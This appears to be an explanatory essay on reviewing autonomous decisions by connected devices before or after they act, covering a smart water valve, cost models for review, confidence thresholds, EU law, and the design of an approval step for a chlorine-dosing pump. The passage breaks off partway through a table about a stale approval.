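# Accountability in AI-enabled Internet-of-Things systems: reviewing autonomous decisions before or after they are carried out

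## What it means to hold a connected device's decisions to account

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of network-connected physical objects that can measure or act on their surroundings, such as thermostats, street lights, door locks, water valves and cars. *IoT Definitions* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an IoT device as having at least one transducer, meaning a sensor or an actuator that interacts directly with the physical world, and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. An IoT product is the device plus whatever else the buyer needs to use it beyond its basic functions, often a phone app and a cloud service.

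An object can pass that test without being intelligent. A smart object also senses its surroundings, makes decisions using software and can act on those surroundings. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (Loke, 2019), a review of the field's ethical problems, links the growing autonomy of such objects to the AI that manufacturers now embed in them.

The path from measurement to effect is fairly standard, and *Networks of 'Things'* (Voas, 2016), a NIST publication, divides it into five building blocks. Sensors produce data, and aggregators condense it into something usable. Communication channels carry the data, and external utilities such as cloud computers supply processing power. The last block is the decision trigger, a conditional expression, usually if-then, whose output can drive a motor, a brake or a valve. Actuation turns the decision into a physical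 effect. The trigger's output may also return to the network as new data and help shape the next decision.

### A valve on the water main

One household example is the Flo, a shutoff valve that the plumbing manufacturer Moen sells for a home's main water supply line. Moen's *FloSense, explained* describes how the software learns the household's normal water use over seven days and then watches for departures from it. If water runs for much longer than usual, the system sends an alert to the owner's phone. According to Moen's *Water System Shutoff*, the valve may close on its own if the owner does not reply within five minutes, and the event goes into an activity log.

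Missing a leak and shutting off the water unnecessarily can both cause problems. A University of Florida case study of the product (2025) describes how water from an unseen leak inside a wall can trickle down to ceilings, lower floors and the foundation. Moen gives the example of someone who normally showers for half an hour but decides one day to shower for an hour. After thirty minutes, the system sends a critical alert while the person best placed to answer it is still in the shower, and if nobody clears the alert, the water stops.

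### Who owes the explanation

*Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) defines accountability as apportioning responsibility for a particular occurrence and determining who owes an explanation for it, and to whom. These questions may have different answers. For example, the company responsible for a faulty component may owe its explanation to a business customer, who in turn owes one to an injured person or a regulator.

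The word "accountability" is also used more loosely, which causes problems in engineering. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) distinguish accountability as a virtue (being open and responsive) from accountability as a mechanism, in which an actor gives an account to a forum that can deliberate on it and impose consequences. They adopt the second sense and criticise attempts to build "accountable AI" because these tend to turn a relation between organisations and the people they answer to into a technical feature. This criticism seems right for connected devices, since a valve's log file can help someone hold the manufacturer to account, but the valve itself cannot compensate anyone for water damage.

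IoT products rarely involve only one manufacturer and one device, which makes it harder to trace a decision to its source. Moen's *The Flo Smart Water Monitor and Shutoff Device* lists integrations with Alarm.com, Amazon Alexa, Google Home, Nice and Ring, and Home Assistant's *Flo* documents a switch that lets users of that home-automation software open and close the same valve. If the water stops one afternoon, the cause could be Moen's leak detection, an automation the owner wrote a year ago and forgot, or a command from another linked service, and the owner cannot tell which by looking at the tap.

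Norval and colleagues call such arrangements systems of systems, meaning separately run systems that exchange data and together produce a function that none of them produces alone. A faulty reading in one can spread through the others and cause a failure far away and much later. A related difficulty, called the problem of "many hands" in older literature on responsibility, is that so many people contributed to an outcome that none of them seems answerable for it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that supply chains make this problem worse because the contributors now belong to different organisations, each of which keeps control of its own part and sells it as a running service. Their example is a home thermostat that follows data from a national weather service, which draws on thermometers that other parties own. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what any one participant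 can see, which may lie only a step or two along the chain.

Norval and colleagues describe an invented case in which a car made by "CarNet" strikes a pedestrian at a red light on a dim street. The car's automatic braking never engaged because its object-recognition model, supplied by a second firm, "CloudVision", detected neither the light nor the pedestrian. The car's copy of the model was seven months old and performed badly in the dark. CarNet says that the driver should have updated the software and paid attention. CloudVision says that CarNet should have made updates automatic, and produces a contract containing usage restrictions. The street was dim because a lighting contractor had relied on a mapping service that wrongly reported an empty road. The investigator can trace these causes only because the firms had kept records, as their contracts required. Norval and colleagues favour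 such records, and firms in real supply chains may disclose much less. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still finds little empirical documentation of which organisations supply which others.

The legal analysis in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why the user of an AI system may not know of a risk. Suppliers may withhold the knowledge for commercial reasons, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when their separate technologies interact. Holding one party responsible for the whole outcome makes little sense in those conditions. The paper instead proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. The last criterion matters a great deal to designers, because anyone who could have stopped a decision before the device carried it out was able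 to prevent harm in a way that others were not.

### Three moments at which someone can look

Outsiders can scrutinise a device's decisions at three points: before the product ships, between a particular decision and its actuation, and afterwards.

Approval before release covers the system as a whole. It can catch defects that every copy shares, and it is the natural time to rule out actions that the device must never take. However, the approver examines only the system and its test cases, not the decisions the device will later make in use. Testing can also miss rare but important errors. Voas gives the example of a decision trigger that should output 1 for only 10 of a million possible inputs and 0 for the rest. A program that always returns 0 is wrong on all ten of those inputs but is still 99.999% reliable. A tester who draws 10,000 inputs at random has less than a one-in-ten chance of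 hitting any of the ten (1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095). A leak detector poses a similar problem, since the correct output on almost every day is to leave the water on. Testers can improve their odds by targeting the rare cases or, as Voas suggests, by building self-tests into the parts that feed the trigger. Software that learns is harder still to test, because each Flo adapts to its house after factory testing is over.

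A pre-execution audit is a review of one proposed decision, before actuation, by a person or program outside the component that made it. The reviewer can see the real situation and still prevent harm, but the review delays action and depends on somebody answering. Moen's five-minute alert is a weak form of such an audit, because the valve closes unless the owner objects. Every design of this kind needs a fallback state, which is what the device does when no approval arrives, and Moen has chosen a closed valve. The audit also needs a working connection. Moen warns that when the Flo is offline, it may still shut off the water, but the owner receives no alert and so cannot review the decision. A reviewer who sees one case at a time, through whatever data the device sends, can also approve a mistake or miss a pattern that is visible only across many cases.

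Post-hoc evaluation assesses a decision after the device has carried it out, using records and reconstruction. It comes too late to protect a pedestrian harmed by that decision, but it lets reviewers see the consequences, take time to question everyone involved, and try to correct the next decision. It depends on what data was stored, which is why Norval and colleagues emphasize decision provenance, the recording of the data flows that lead up to a decision and follow from it.

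Knowing the outcome can also tempt reviewers to judge a decision by it. A decision's soundness depends on what the system knew or should have known at the time, regardless of what happened next. Cutting off the hour-long shower was a nuisance, but it may have been a sound decision because the software had precedent only for thirty minutes. Whether Moen should have given the software more information is a separate question for the company. The example also shows why someone other than the device must evaluate its decisions. According to Moen, the software learns only from water events that run to completion, so a shutoff that interrupts a harmless shower teaches it nothing about the household and counts as successfully protecting the home.

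### Design for Accountability

A book chapter by engineers at the University of Algarve and in Lisbon explicitly addresses the choice between reviewing decisions before or after they are carried out. In *Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence*, Semião, Santos and colleagues (2020) start from Design for Testability, a practice among chip designers. Those designers consider a circuit bad if it cannot be tested cheaply, so they add access points for testing from the outset. Semião and colleagues propose extending the practice from correct operation to the soundness of decisions, and call the result Design for Accountability.

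Under the chapter's rule, when a decision is reviewed depends on how much power the designers give smart objects and on the domain of application. If the objects may make autonomous decisions, the design must allow those decisions to be evaluated for soundness after the system has operated. If they may not, an external auditor scrutinises each decision first, and the system implements or drops it depending on the auditor's judgement. According to the chapter, autonomous vehicles in urban traffic must decide by themselves in real time, but in other applications it "may be rewarding" to evaluate decisions first, given time and resources.

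Semião and colleagues add several requirements to this rule. Each object should have a list of actions it must not take autonomously. Smart objects should report the changes that learning makes to their software, because an outside tester must know what to test. Designers should fix metrics in advance, such as a range of acceptable values. The chapter defines the quality of a decision as its ability to achieve pre-specified goals, which emphasises results more than soundness in the sense above. Audits may be periodic where consequences take years to show, as in medicine, but in safety-critical systems evaluation must happen as soon as possible.

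The chapter is presented only as a proposal. It does not describe a working auditor, measure delay or compare error rates, and it calls for significant research before sound solutions exist. It also describes objects throughout as accountable, much as children become accountable as they grow up. Cobbe and colleagues warn against describing objects this way. The objection does not apply to the two branches if they are read as duties on the designer.

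### Outside the device, outside the company

The term "external auditor" is ambiguous. In the chapter by Semião and colleagues, the judge may be the object itself, a "master" object above it, a human or an independent agent. Norval and colleagues include both regulators and the technology firm's own staff among possible overseers. A reviewer can therefore be separate from the device or from the firm without being separate from both.

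| Reviewer | Outside the device? | Outside the company that runs it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checker built into the device by its maker | No | No |
| Checker inside the device that another firm writes and controls | No | Yes |
| The maker's cloud service or control-room staff | Yes | No |
| The valve's owner answering an alert | Yes | Yes |
| A regulator or court-appointed investigator | Yes | Yes |

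Reviewing decisions away from the device protects against shared faults, because a checker that reads the same broken sensor as the component it checks will often agree with it. This takes time, since the device has to send a question and wait for an answer. Review from outside the company protects against shared interests. An employee who reviews the firm's braking decisions may be excellent at spotting errors and still have reasons not to publish them. Outside review need not delay the decision, because an investigator can arrive weeks later. In a long supply chain, however, a separate company may still have an interest in the outcome. CloudVision is a different firm from CarNet, but it would be a poor choice to judge who was at fault for the accident.

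### The deadline belongs to the decision

Semião and colleagues choose between review before and after the action by application, separating urban vehicles from applications with time to spare. This is a reasonable first approximation, but it is too coarse to design a system from. Every decision has a deadline, the latest moment at which the action still serves its purpose. Review latency is the time from sending a proposed decision for review to receiving the answer, including queueing. Prior review can work only if the answer arrives with enough time left to act before the deadline, and both the deadline and the latency vary between decisions within the same machine. The chapter comes close to this point in an analogy with human conscience, where people judge an action in advance if they have time and afterwards if they must act fast. However, its engineering rule depends on the application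 rather than on the time available for each decision.

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car has milliseconds to decide whether to brake, so no outside reviewer can take part. When the same car has stopped behind a parked delivery van and must decide whether to cross the centre line, it can often wait a minute for advice from a remote operator. In the CarNet case, the decision whether to keep driving with an outdated recognition model stayed open for seven months. Classing the whole car as time-critical would exempt the last two decisions from prior review because the first is too fast for it, while requiring approval for everything the car does would delay braking.

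The Flo water valve's decisions also differ in how much time they leave for review. When the system detects a possible leak, it waits five minutes before closing the valve. It also closes the valve briefly every day to test the pipes for lost pressure. The software schedules this test for when the household is least likely to need water, so an owner could review the schedule days ahead.

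## Sorting decisions into those that need prior review and those that do not

Sorting starts with a list of everything the device can do to the physical world, divided into narrow entries. "Control irrigation" is too broad because it covers both a ten-minute watering and an injection of pesticide into the pipes, which need different review rules. A usable entry names one action and its limits, such as opening the valve of one field for up to ten minutes. The list should also include inaction where it can do damage, since a grower can lose the crop if frost sprinklers stay off on a freezing night.

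Designers then rate each entry. Besides its deadline, they consider its severity (how much harm an unsound action would do), reversibility (how fully and easily somebody could undo the action), uncertainty (how likely the device is to get this kind of decision wrong) and frequency, which matters because every review takes somebody's time. They should also record who would be harmed, since that may not be the owner who chose the device. The table applies these criteria to an invented farm controller that operates irrigation valves and a pump for injecting chemicals into the water.

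| Proposed action | Deadline | Severity if unsound | Can someone undo it? | Uncertainty | Frequency | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water one field for ten minutes | A few hours | Slight | Yes, the soil dries | Low | Dozens a day | Farmer |
| Inject a dose of chemical | Half a day | Severe | No | Low | Weekly | Farmer, neighbours, anyone downstream |
| Stop the pump when pressure collapses | Seconds | Slight | Yes, by restarting | Low | A few times a year | Farmer |
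| Leave the frost sprinklers off | Half an hour | Severe | No | High | A few nights a year | Farmer |
| Exceed the daily water limit | A day | Moderate | Partly | Moderate | Monthly | Farmer, others using the same well |

Some of these ratings depend on each other. A mistake is reversible only if somebody notices it in time, so overwatering that takes a minute to stop may still kill seedlings if nobody visits the field for a week. Small harms can also add up. A stuck moisture sensor might trigger the same ten-minute watering every hour, and each watering would look harmless. The table therefore lists exceeding the daily limit as a separate action. The controller can water freely below the limit, but a person decides whether to exceed it.

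The last column can change a rating that looks settled. Loke imagines a smart door in a burning building that can let one person through only by admitting smoke that may harm others. In another of his hypothetical cases, a water-rationing system conserves water for all households at the expense of some urgent uses. An owner can accept a risk to his own lawn but cannot accept one for a neighbour, so a low severity for the owner should not determine whether a decision needs prior review.

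### Decisions that cannot wait for an answer

The first test is whether an answer can arrive before the deadline. If it cannot, there is no need to estimate the benefits or drawbacks of prior review. Suppose the farm manager usually answers within ten minutes, but can take two hours at harvest time and eight hours overnight. Stopping the pump is too urgent to pass this test on any day, but chemical dosing can wait for an answer even if the request arrives at midnight. The frost sprinklers would pass if the manager answered in the usual ten minutes, but frost tends to come while the manager is asleep. The test should therefore use the response time under bad conditions, such as when there is a long queue of requests.

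Failing the test does not make autonomous action acceptable. The designers can still put the action on a list of forbidden actions, as Semião and colleagues propose, or allow it subject to checks inside the device, as with emergency braking. Sometimes they can also arrange for the decision to be made earlier. For example, the manager could approve a rule in the afternoon that the sprinklers start if the temperature falls below 1 °C. The manager would then have reviewed the decision hours before it might be needed, and the controller would only have to apply the rule at night.

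### When review is worth its cost

For the decisions that can wait, a comparison of expected costs gives a starting point. The model here is an illustration with invented figures, and has no standing as a standard. Review first when

**p · d · H > c + D + (1 − p) · f · B**

In this formula, p is the chance that the proposed action is unsound, d is the share of unsound actions that the reviewer catches, and H is the harm that an unsound action does. The cost of the review is c, and D is the loss caused by the delay. The reviewer wrongly blocks a share f of sound actions, losing a benefit B each time.

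The inequality follows from comparing the two policies. If the device acts alone, the expected harm is p · H. If a reviewer checks first, the unsound actions the reviewer misses cause expected harm of p · (1 − d) · H, so review prevents expected harm of p · d · H. The inequality sets this reduction against the burden of reviewing and delaying every decision, plus the benefit lost when the reviewer stops an action that should have gone ahead.

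Suppose 2% of a farm controller's proposed actions are unsound, and a reviewer catches 80% of those but wrongly blocks 5% of sound ones. Each review costs €3, and the delay costs another €1. If an unsound chemical dose costs €5,000 and a wrongly blocked one costs €40, review prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × €5,000 = €80 of expected harm. It costs €3 + €1 + 0.98 × 0.05 × €40, or about €6, so the controller should wait for approval. For a ten-minute watering that does €5 of harm if unsound, review prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × €5 = €0.08 of expected harm and costs at least €4, so the controller should act alone. On a farm with forty fields, each watered three times a day, reviewing every watering would cost at least €480 a day and prevent less than €10 of harm.

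It is also useful to solve for the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

**p\* = (c + D + f · B) / (d · H + f · B)**

For the chemical dose, this is 6 / 4,002, or about 0.15%. Review would still be worthwhile if the estimate of 2% were ten times too high. For the watering, no value of p makes review worthwhile. Even if the watering were certain to be unsound, the reviewer would prevent an average of 4 units of harm (0.8 × 5), which only equals the cost of the review and delay.

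### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows p when a product is new. The designers can estimate it by having the controller propose doses without applying them and an agronomist judge the proposals, although a short trial may miss rare faults. They only need to know whether p is above or below the break-even value of 0.15%, which is easier than finding its exact value. A software update or a new crop can change p, so the designers need to repeat the sorting after either.

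The value of d can be more misleading. With the other figures unchanged, review just about justifies its cost if the reviewer catches 6% of unsound doses. Suppose that the flow meter reads too low and the controller prepares too large a dose. The manager sees the same reading in the phone app and approves the dose. A manager who catches 80% of mistakes overall may catch almost none of this kind, and at d = 5% the review prevents only 5 of harm for a cost of about 6. In this case, adding a second flow meter would prevent more harm than adding a second manager.

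If H covers only the farmer's own losses, the farmer will review too few decisions, because a bad dose that reaches a neighbour's well might cost the neighbour far more than the crop was worth. Adding the neighbour's loss to H fixes this, but the method still lets time saved for one person offset harm to another. Some designers will reasonably decide that certain actions need approval, or should not happen at all, regardless of the result of the calculation.

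Review can also be useful when it doesn't change the decision. It lets the manager notice that doses are gradually rising over the season, provides judged examples that can improve the estimate of p, and ensures that someone saw the proposal and can explain why it went ahead. I think this last benefit is small for frequent actions, because a manager who approves 120 waterings a day could explain very few of them.

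### Acting alone only when confident

Sorting by type of action treats every chemical dose alike, although some are routine and others unusual. A middle course is for the device to act alone when its confidence is high and request review when it is low. The basic version is C. K. Chow's reject rule of 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out for a choice between two answers. Let an error carry a loss of 1 and a request for review a loss of r. If the device's confidence in its answer is q, acting alone has an expected loss of 1 − q, so the device should act only when q exceeds 1 − r. If r is 0.2, the device acts alone when its confidence is above 80% and otherwise requests review.

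The cost of asking can vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule that allows for this, so the threshold can differ between a request at noon and one that wakes the manager at three in the morning. The cost of an error matters just as much. For the chemical dose, with its fallible reviewer, the break-even chance of 0.15% means a confidence threshold of 99.85%.

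Chow's rule depends on how unsure the device is, but not on whether the reviewer would do any better. Methods known as learning to defer take both into account. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the problem in 2018, building the human expert's decisions into the loss that training tries to minimise. Suppose a controller is right 80% of the time about both leaf disease and sensor faults, while an agronomist is right 95% of the time about disease but only 70% of the time about faults. Chow's rule would treat disease and fault cases alike. A system that had learned to defer would send her the disease cases, if the gain in accuracy justified the request, and decide the fault cases itself.

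These methods need records of how reviewers answered in the past, which a new product does not have. The true loss is also hard to minimise directly, so researchers train with substitute formulas. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work showing that some substitutes fit the data poorly despite their theoretical guarantees. Reviewers also change, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies.

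All of this depends on calibration, meaning that the device's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among decisions made at 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has. Moderate errors may do little damage, because the rule uses only the side of the threshold on which the confidence falls. With a threshold of 80%, the result is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports findings by Fumera and colleagues that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong. They propose separate thresholds for different classes of answer.

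Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence. If the farm controller reports 99.9% confidence in doses that are sound only 98% of the time, it will skip review of those doses, even though a review prevents 80 of harm at a cost of 6. One farm cannot easily detect this problem. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.15%, the designers would need about 2,000 consecutive sound doses, which would take 38 years at one dose a week. They could pool data from many similar farms, but until they have that data, infrequent actions that could do severe harm should go to a reviewer however confident the device is. Confidence-based review suits actions that happen often enough for designers to check the device's confidence against results, and whose errors do little harm in the meantime.

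### Two published schemes

*A Risk-Based IoT Decision-Making Framework Based on Literature Review* (Hussain, Nugent and colleagues, 2021) applies a confidence threshold to a smart home. The system acts automatically at a confidence of 0.8 or more and otherwise calls for further investigation. It infers what a resident is doing from a smartwatch and sensors on doors, furniture and household objects. In the paper's example, the resident has diabetes and the system switches off a medication reminder once it detects that the person has taken the medicine, so a false detection could lead to a missed dose.

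The data came from one 24-year-old student, who carried out 24 kinds of activity over ten days in a laboratory flat. Hussain and colleagues divided the recordings into five-second windows, trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and then calibrated its probabilities. Accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, but log loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, fell from 0.76 to 0.51. Calibration therefore improved the confidence scores, which a scheme of this kind relies on, more than it improved the answers.

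For the activities relevant to diabetes, the framework classed 53.38% of windows as reliable and 42.59% as transitions between activities. The remaining 4.03%, which it classed as noise, went to a person. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the operator is not overloaded. However, the low figure depends on handling transitions by waiting to see what happens. Waiting works for a reminder, which can stay on, but a device that must act sooner might have to send many transitions to a person too. Even 4% can be a lot of work, because these activities fill about 2,700 windows in the ten days. The same share of those windows would mean roughly eleven referrals a day for each resident, although neighbouring windows might belong to one event.

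In one of Hussain and colleagues' examples, the calibrated model classified a window as lunch with a confidence of 0.98 when the resident, a student, was taking medication. The researchers could label this as noise because they knew what the student was really doing, but in an ordinary home the software would have only the confidence score. They add a useful safeguard. The system treats a confident reading as reliable only if about half a minute of further readings supports it, and otherwise sends a reminder and asks the resident to confirm. This would catch a momentary glitch but not a stuck sensor.

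The framework is weaker on costs. It includes a formula for the expected cost of acting or abstaining, but the negative "costs" in its worked example are just the confidence minus 0.8 and include no estimate of harm. The 0.8 is an illustrative value that users may change. Under Chow's rule, it implies that asking costs a fifth as much as a mistake, and that ratio is unlikely to hold for both a misread snack and a missed dose of medicine. The evidence is also limited because the rules are fixed and the paper's first author acted as the expert who recommended actions.

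A confidence score cannot settle every question about medication. Loke describes EthEL, a reminder robot that has to balance a patient's freedom to refuse medicine against the danger of going without it. The robot may have correctly detected that the patient has not taken the pill, but it still has to decide when to tell a carer. A learning program used example cases to derive the rule that the robot should challenge the patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare. Even with better sensors, this would require a judgement about severity and about who may decide.

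The older and more general scheme, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have a different level of automation. For choosing and carrying out actions, the scheme uses a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

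Level 5 is a full pre-execution audit, while Moen's five-minute leak alert is at level 6. If the owner is asleep and does not respond, a level 6 system closes the valve, whereas a level 5 system does nothing. A designer who picks a level therefore also picks what happens when nobody responds, and should check that this is the safer outcome. Separating the stages is helpful for the farm controller, which could gather and analyse soil data and choose a chemical dose automatically, but still need approval to inject it.

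Parasuraman and colleagues judge a level of automation primarily by its effect on human performance, including workload, situation awareness and complacency, and secondarily by its reliability and the cost of errors. The cost model above treats the reviewer's catch rate d as fixed, but in practice it may fall because the device is usually right and the manager stops looking closely. Hussain and colleagues' threshold doesn't account for this decline either. Designers need the cost comparison to decide which actions deserve review, and then need to ask whether a person who receives all those requests would still catch errors.

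### Where European law limits the choice

The law constrains this choice for some decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not cover an automated decision to water a field, but it could cover one to disable a leased car after a missed payment, since that decision uses personal data and may leave someone unable to get to work.

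Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. That intervention can come after the decision, so the article does not always require prior review. Where no exception applies, a human has to take part before the decision takes effect, and involving a clerk with no authority to refuse would do little to show that the decision was not "solely" automated. Decisions based on health data face tighter conditions, which matters for medical devices. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that those amendments were still under negotiation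 after the AI part of the package became law in July 2026.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by use, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in operation. The oversight measures must fit the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. None of this requires them to approve each decision. A monitored system with a stop control may therefore comply where prior approval would be too slow, although a stop control is little use for an action that takes milliseconds.

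The Act does require prior review in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as faces on camera, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Exceptions apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law. The Act does not count confirming a person's claimed identity as remote identification. A building's cameras that match visitors against a watch list and lock a door would therefore need a very different design from a lock that only confirms a resident's identity.

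These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to two fixed dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, with medical devices, toys and lifts as examples

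Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Annex III duties had been due on 2 August 2026, and that organisations using high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing them are competent. An AI safety component in a town's water supply could come under these duties, while a leak detector in a single house probably would not. Cars are largely outside both these duties and those due in 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the 2028 date concerns Section A of Annex I, and vehicle-approval law is in Section B, to which Article 14 does not directly apply.

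Legal 500 also describes a transitional rule under which a high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The regulation's recitals apply that test to each type and model. Loke observes that connected devices may spend years inside a building or a street light and receive software upgrades over the internet. A manufacturer that sends such a device a new decision-making model in 2029 will have to work out whether the design has changed enough for Article 14 to apply.

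## Building a review step for decisions that can wait

Requiring approval does little good if the device can act without it. The review step therefore has to sit between the decision-making software and the pump, motor or valve it controls, with no other route to the actuator.

Take an invented waterworks that supplies a small town from a river. Its controller measures the incoming water and sets the rate at which a pump adds chlorine. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive and too much can make the water unfit to drink, so the works requires a person to approve any large change. Each proposal goes through the same steps:

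1. The controller sends the proposed action in a fixed form.
2. A program checks the request against written rules and settles the clear cases.
3. An operator answers the remaining requests by approving, changing, holding or refusing them.
4. The pump carries out the action only if it has a valid approval.
5. The system records the request, the answer and the pump's response.

### Stating the proposal

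A review request has to be as specific as the entries used for sorting. It should name the pump, its present and proposed settings, the readings that prompted the change, the deadline and the fallback state.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar form for robots controlled by AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. Each of the robot's skills has a description listing its inputs, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the permissions it needs, its risk level and how to undo it. Before the robot grasps an object, for example, the object must be visible and the arm ready, and the robot undoes the grasp by letting go and pulling back. The agent can request only these skills, so the checking program never has to interpret free text.

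A fixed form also helps the system recognise duplicates. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and if the controller asks once for an extra 50 g of chlorine, the pump should not add 100 g. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) presents a review system for software agents that converts each proposal to a standard form and computes a short code from it, so that differently worded versions of one request get the same code. Fatmi sent a million duplicate requests through 64 parallel processes, and no action ran twice. A dosing system would also need a number for each request, or it might mistake tomorrow's identical dose for a copy of today's.

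### Checking the rules

The rule checker deals with cases that need no judgement. Suppose the waterworks currently doses 1.0 mg of chlorine per litre. The checker automatically approves changes of up to 0.1 mg and refuses any that would take the dose above 2 mg. All other changes go to an operator.

Qin and colleagues split this review into two stages. The system first checks whether the robot may use the skill in its present setting, and then whether the requested values are acceptable. At the second stage, it can allow, modify, deny or escalate the request. For example, it might let a robot move freely in simulation but reduce its speed near people. Modifying a request saves time, but a smaller action is not always safer, as with a fire door that closes only halfway. Designers should therefore list which values the program may alter and in which direction.

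Qin and colleagues suggest that specialists write some rules, designers derive others from safety standards, and both groups refine them using records of past decisions. They also recommend checking the rules for contradictions, testing them in simulation and loosening them only gradually. If the rules are kept outside the software that makes the decisions, the manufacturer can update either one without changing the other, and different people can control different rules. At the waterworks, engineers could set the threshold for asking an operator while the health authority sets the 2 mg ceiling, so that nobody under pressure to keep the water flowing could raise the ceiling alone.

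### What the operator sees and can answer

The operator needs enough information to disagree with the controller. The screen should include a reading that the controller did not use, such as one from a second chlorine sensor downstream, so that the operator does not have the farm manager's problem with the faulty flow meter.

More explanation does not necessarily help. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2022), in *Accountable AI for Healthcare IoT Systems*, point out that an explanation contributes to accountability only if its reader can interpret it, and that interactive displays improve understanding but take more time. For a request with a deadline, a sensible design shows the proposed change, the main readings and the time left on one screen, and keeps the rest a click away. Testing is needed to find out whether operators catch mistakes with this design.

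Each of the four answers needs its own follow-up:

- **Approve** applies to this request only, under stated conditions and until a stated time.
- **Change** sends the new value back through the rule checker, because an operator who means 1.3 can type 13.
- **Hold** postpones the decision and needs a time at which the request returns. Without one, a hold is a refusal that nobody has taken responsibility for.
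- **Refuse** needs a reason, so that the controller does not send the same request again a minute later.

### When nobody answers

The time limit for an answer must leave enough time for the fallback to work before the deadline. Suppose an upstream sensor detects cloudy storm water that needs more chlorine and will reach the dosing point at 14:45. The fallback, closing the outlet to the town, takes five minutes, so it must begin by 14:40. If the first operator has not replied by 14:20, the system could send the request to a second operator.

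A system "fails closed" if an action cannot go ahead without approval, even when the review step breaks down. Fatmi tested timeouts and emergency stops 200 times, and the system denied or deferred the action every time. Failing closed is a good default for much office software, since a refund that does not go out today can usually go out tomorrow. But a physical device can do harm by staying as it is. If the heating controller in an empty building needs approval to switch on and the caretaker is asleep, the pipes may freeze and burst. Qin and colleagues, whose system also fails closed by default, acknowledge that this can cause failures when time is short. A safer fallback for the heating would be a simple thermostat that keeps the building at 8 °C without approval. The controller would need approval only for warmer settings.

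Designers should work out what each possible fallback does over time. If the waterworks keeps the old dose, poorly disinfected water may start to reach the town soon after 14:45. If it closes the outlet, the town can use a tank of treated water for perhaps six hours, but then the taps run dry and the fire brigade loses its supply. Closing the outlet is therefore the better choice at first, but somebody has to take over before the tank is empty. The fallback must also work without whatever has failed. If no answer arrives because the internet connection is broken, a valve that needs a command from the cloud will not close.

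A timeout can also happen after approval. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) notes that such a timeout may leave the outcome unknown. If the pump does not confirm a command, the controller should read the pump's actual setting before sending the command again.

### Closing the other routes to the actuator

In Fatmi's design, the component that carries out actions rejects any command without a signed approval for that specific action. None of 10,000 attempts to call it directly succeeded. Fatmi reports that valid approvals covered 99.93% of execution attempts in normal operation, and attributes the gap to malformed requests and faults that the test program introduced on purpose.

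Connected devices often have more routes to the actuator than their designers first list. Moen's water valve, for example, takes commands from several other companies' services. At the waterworks, a maintenance laptop or an old remote-control link could change the pump setting without review. The waterworks still needs a manual stop that bypasses the review step, because an operator who sees a chlorine leak should not have to submit a request first.

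### When an approval goes stale

An approval can be sound when the operator gives it and wrong by the time the pump acts. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The following example shows how it might happen on the afternoon of the storm.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Water flows at 200 m³ an hour. The controller proposes raising the chlorine from 200 to 300 g an hour, which would raise the dose from 1.0 to 1.5 mg per litre. |
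| 14:01 | The rule checker sends the request to an operator. |
| 14:12 | The operator approves it until 14:25. The dosing pump is in a cleaning cycle and cannot change its setting yet. |
| 14:18 | An intake pump fails, and the flow drops to 120 m³ an hour. |
| 14:20 | The cleaning cycle ends, and the dosing pump is ready for its new setting. |

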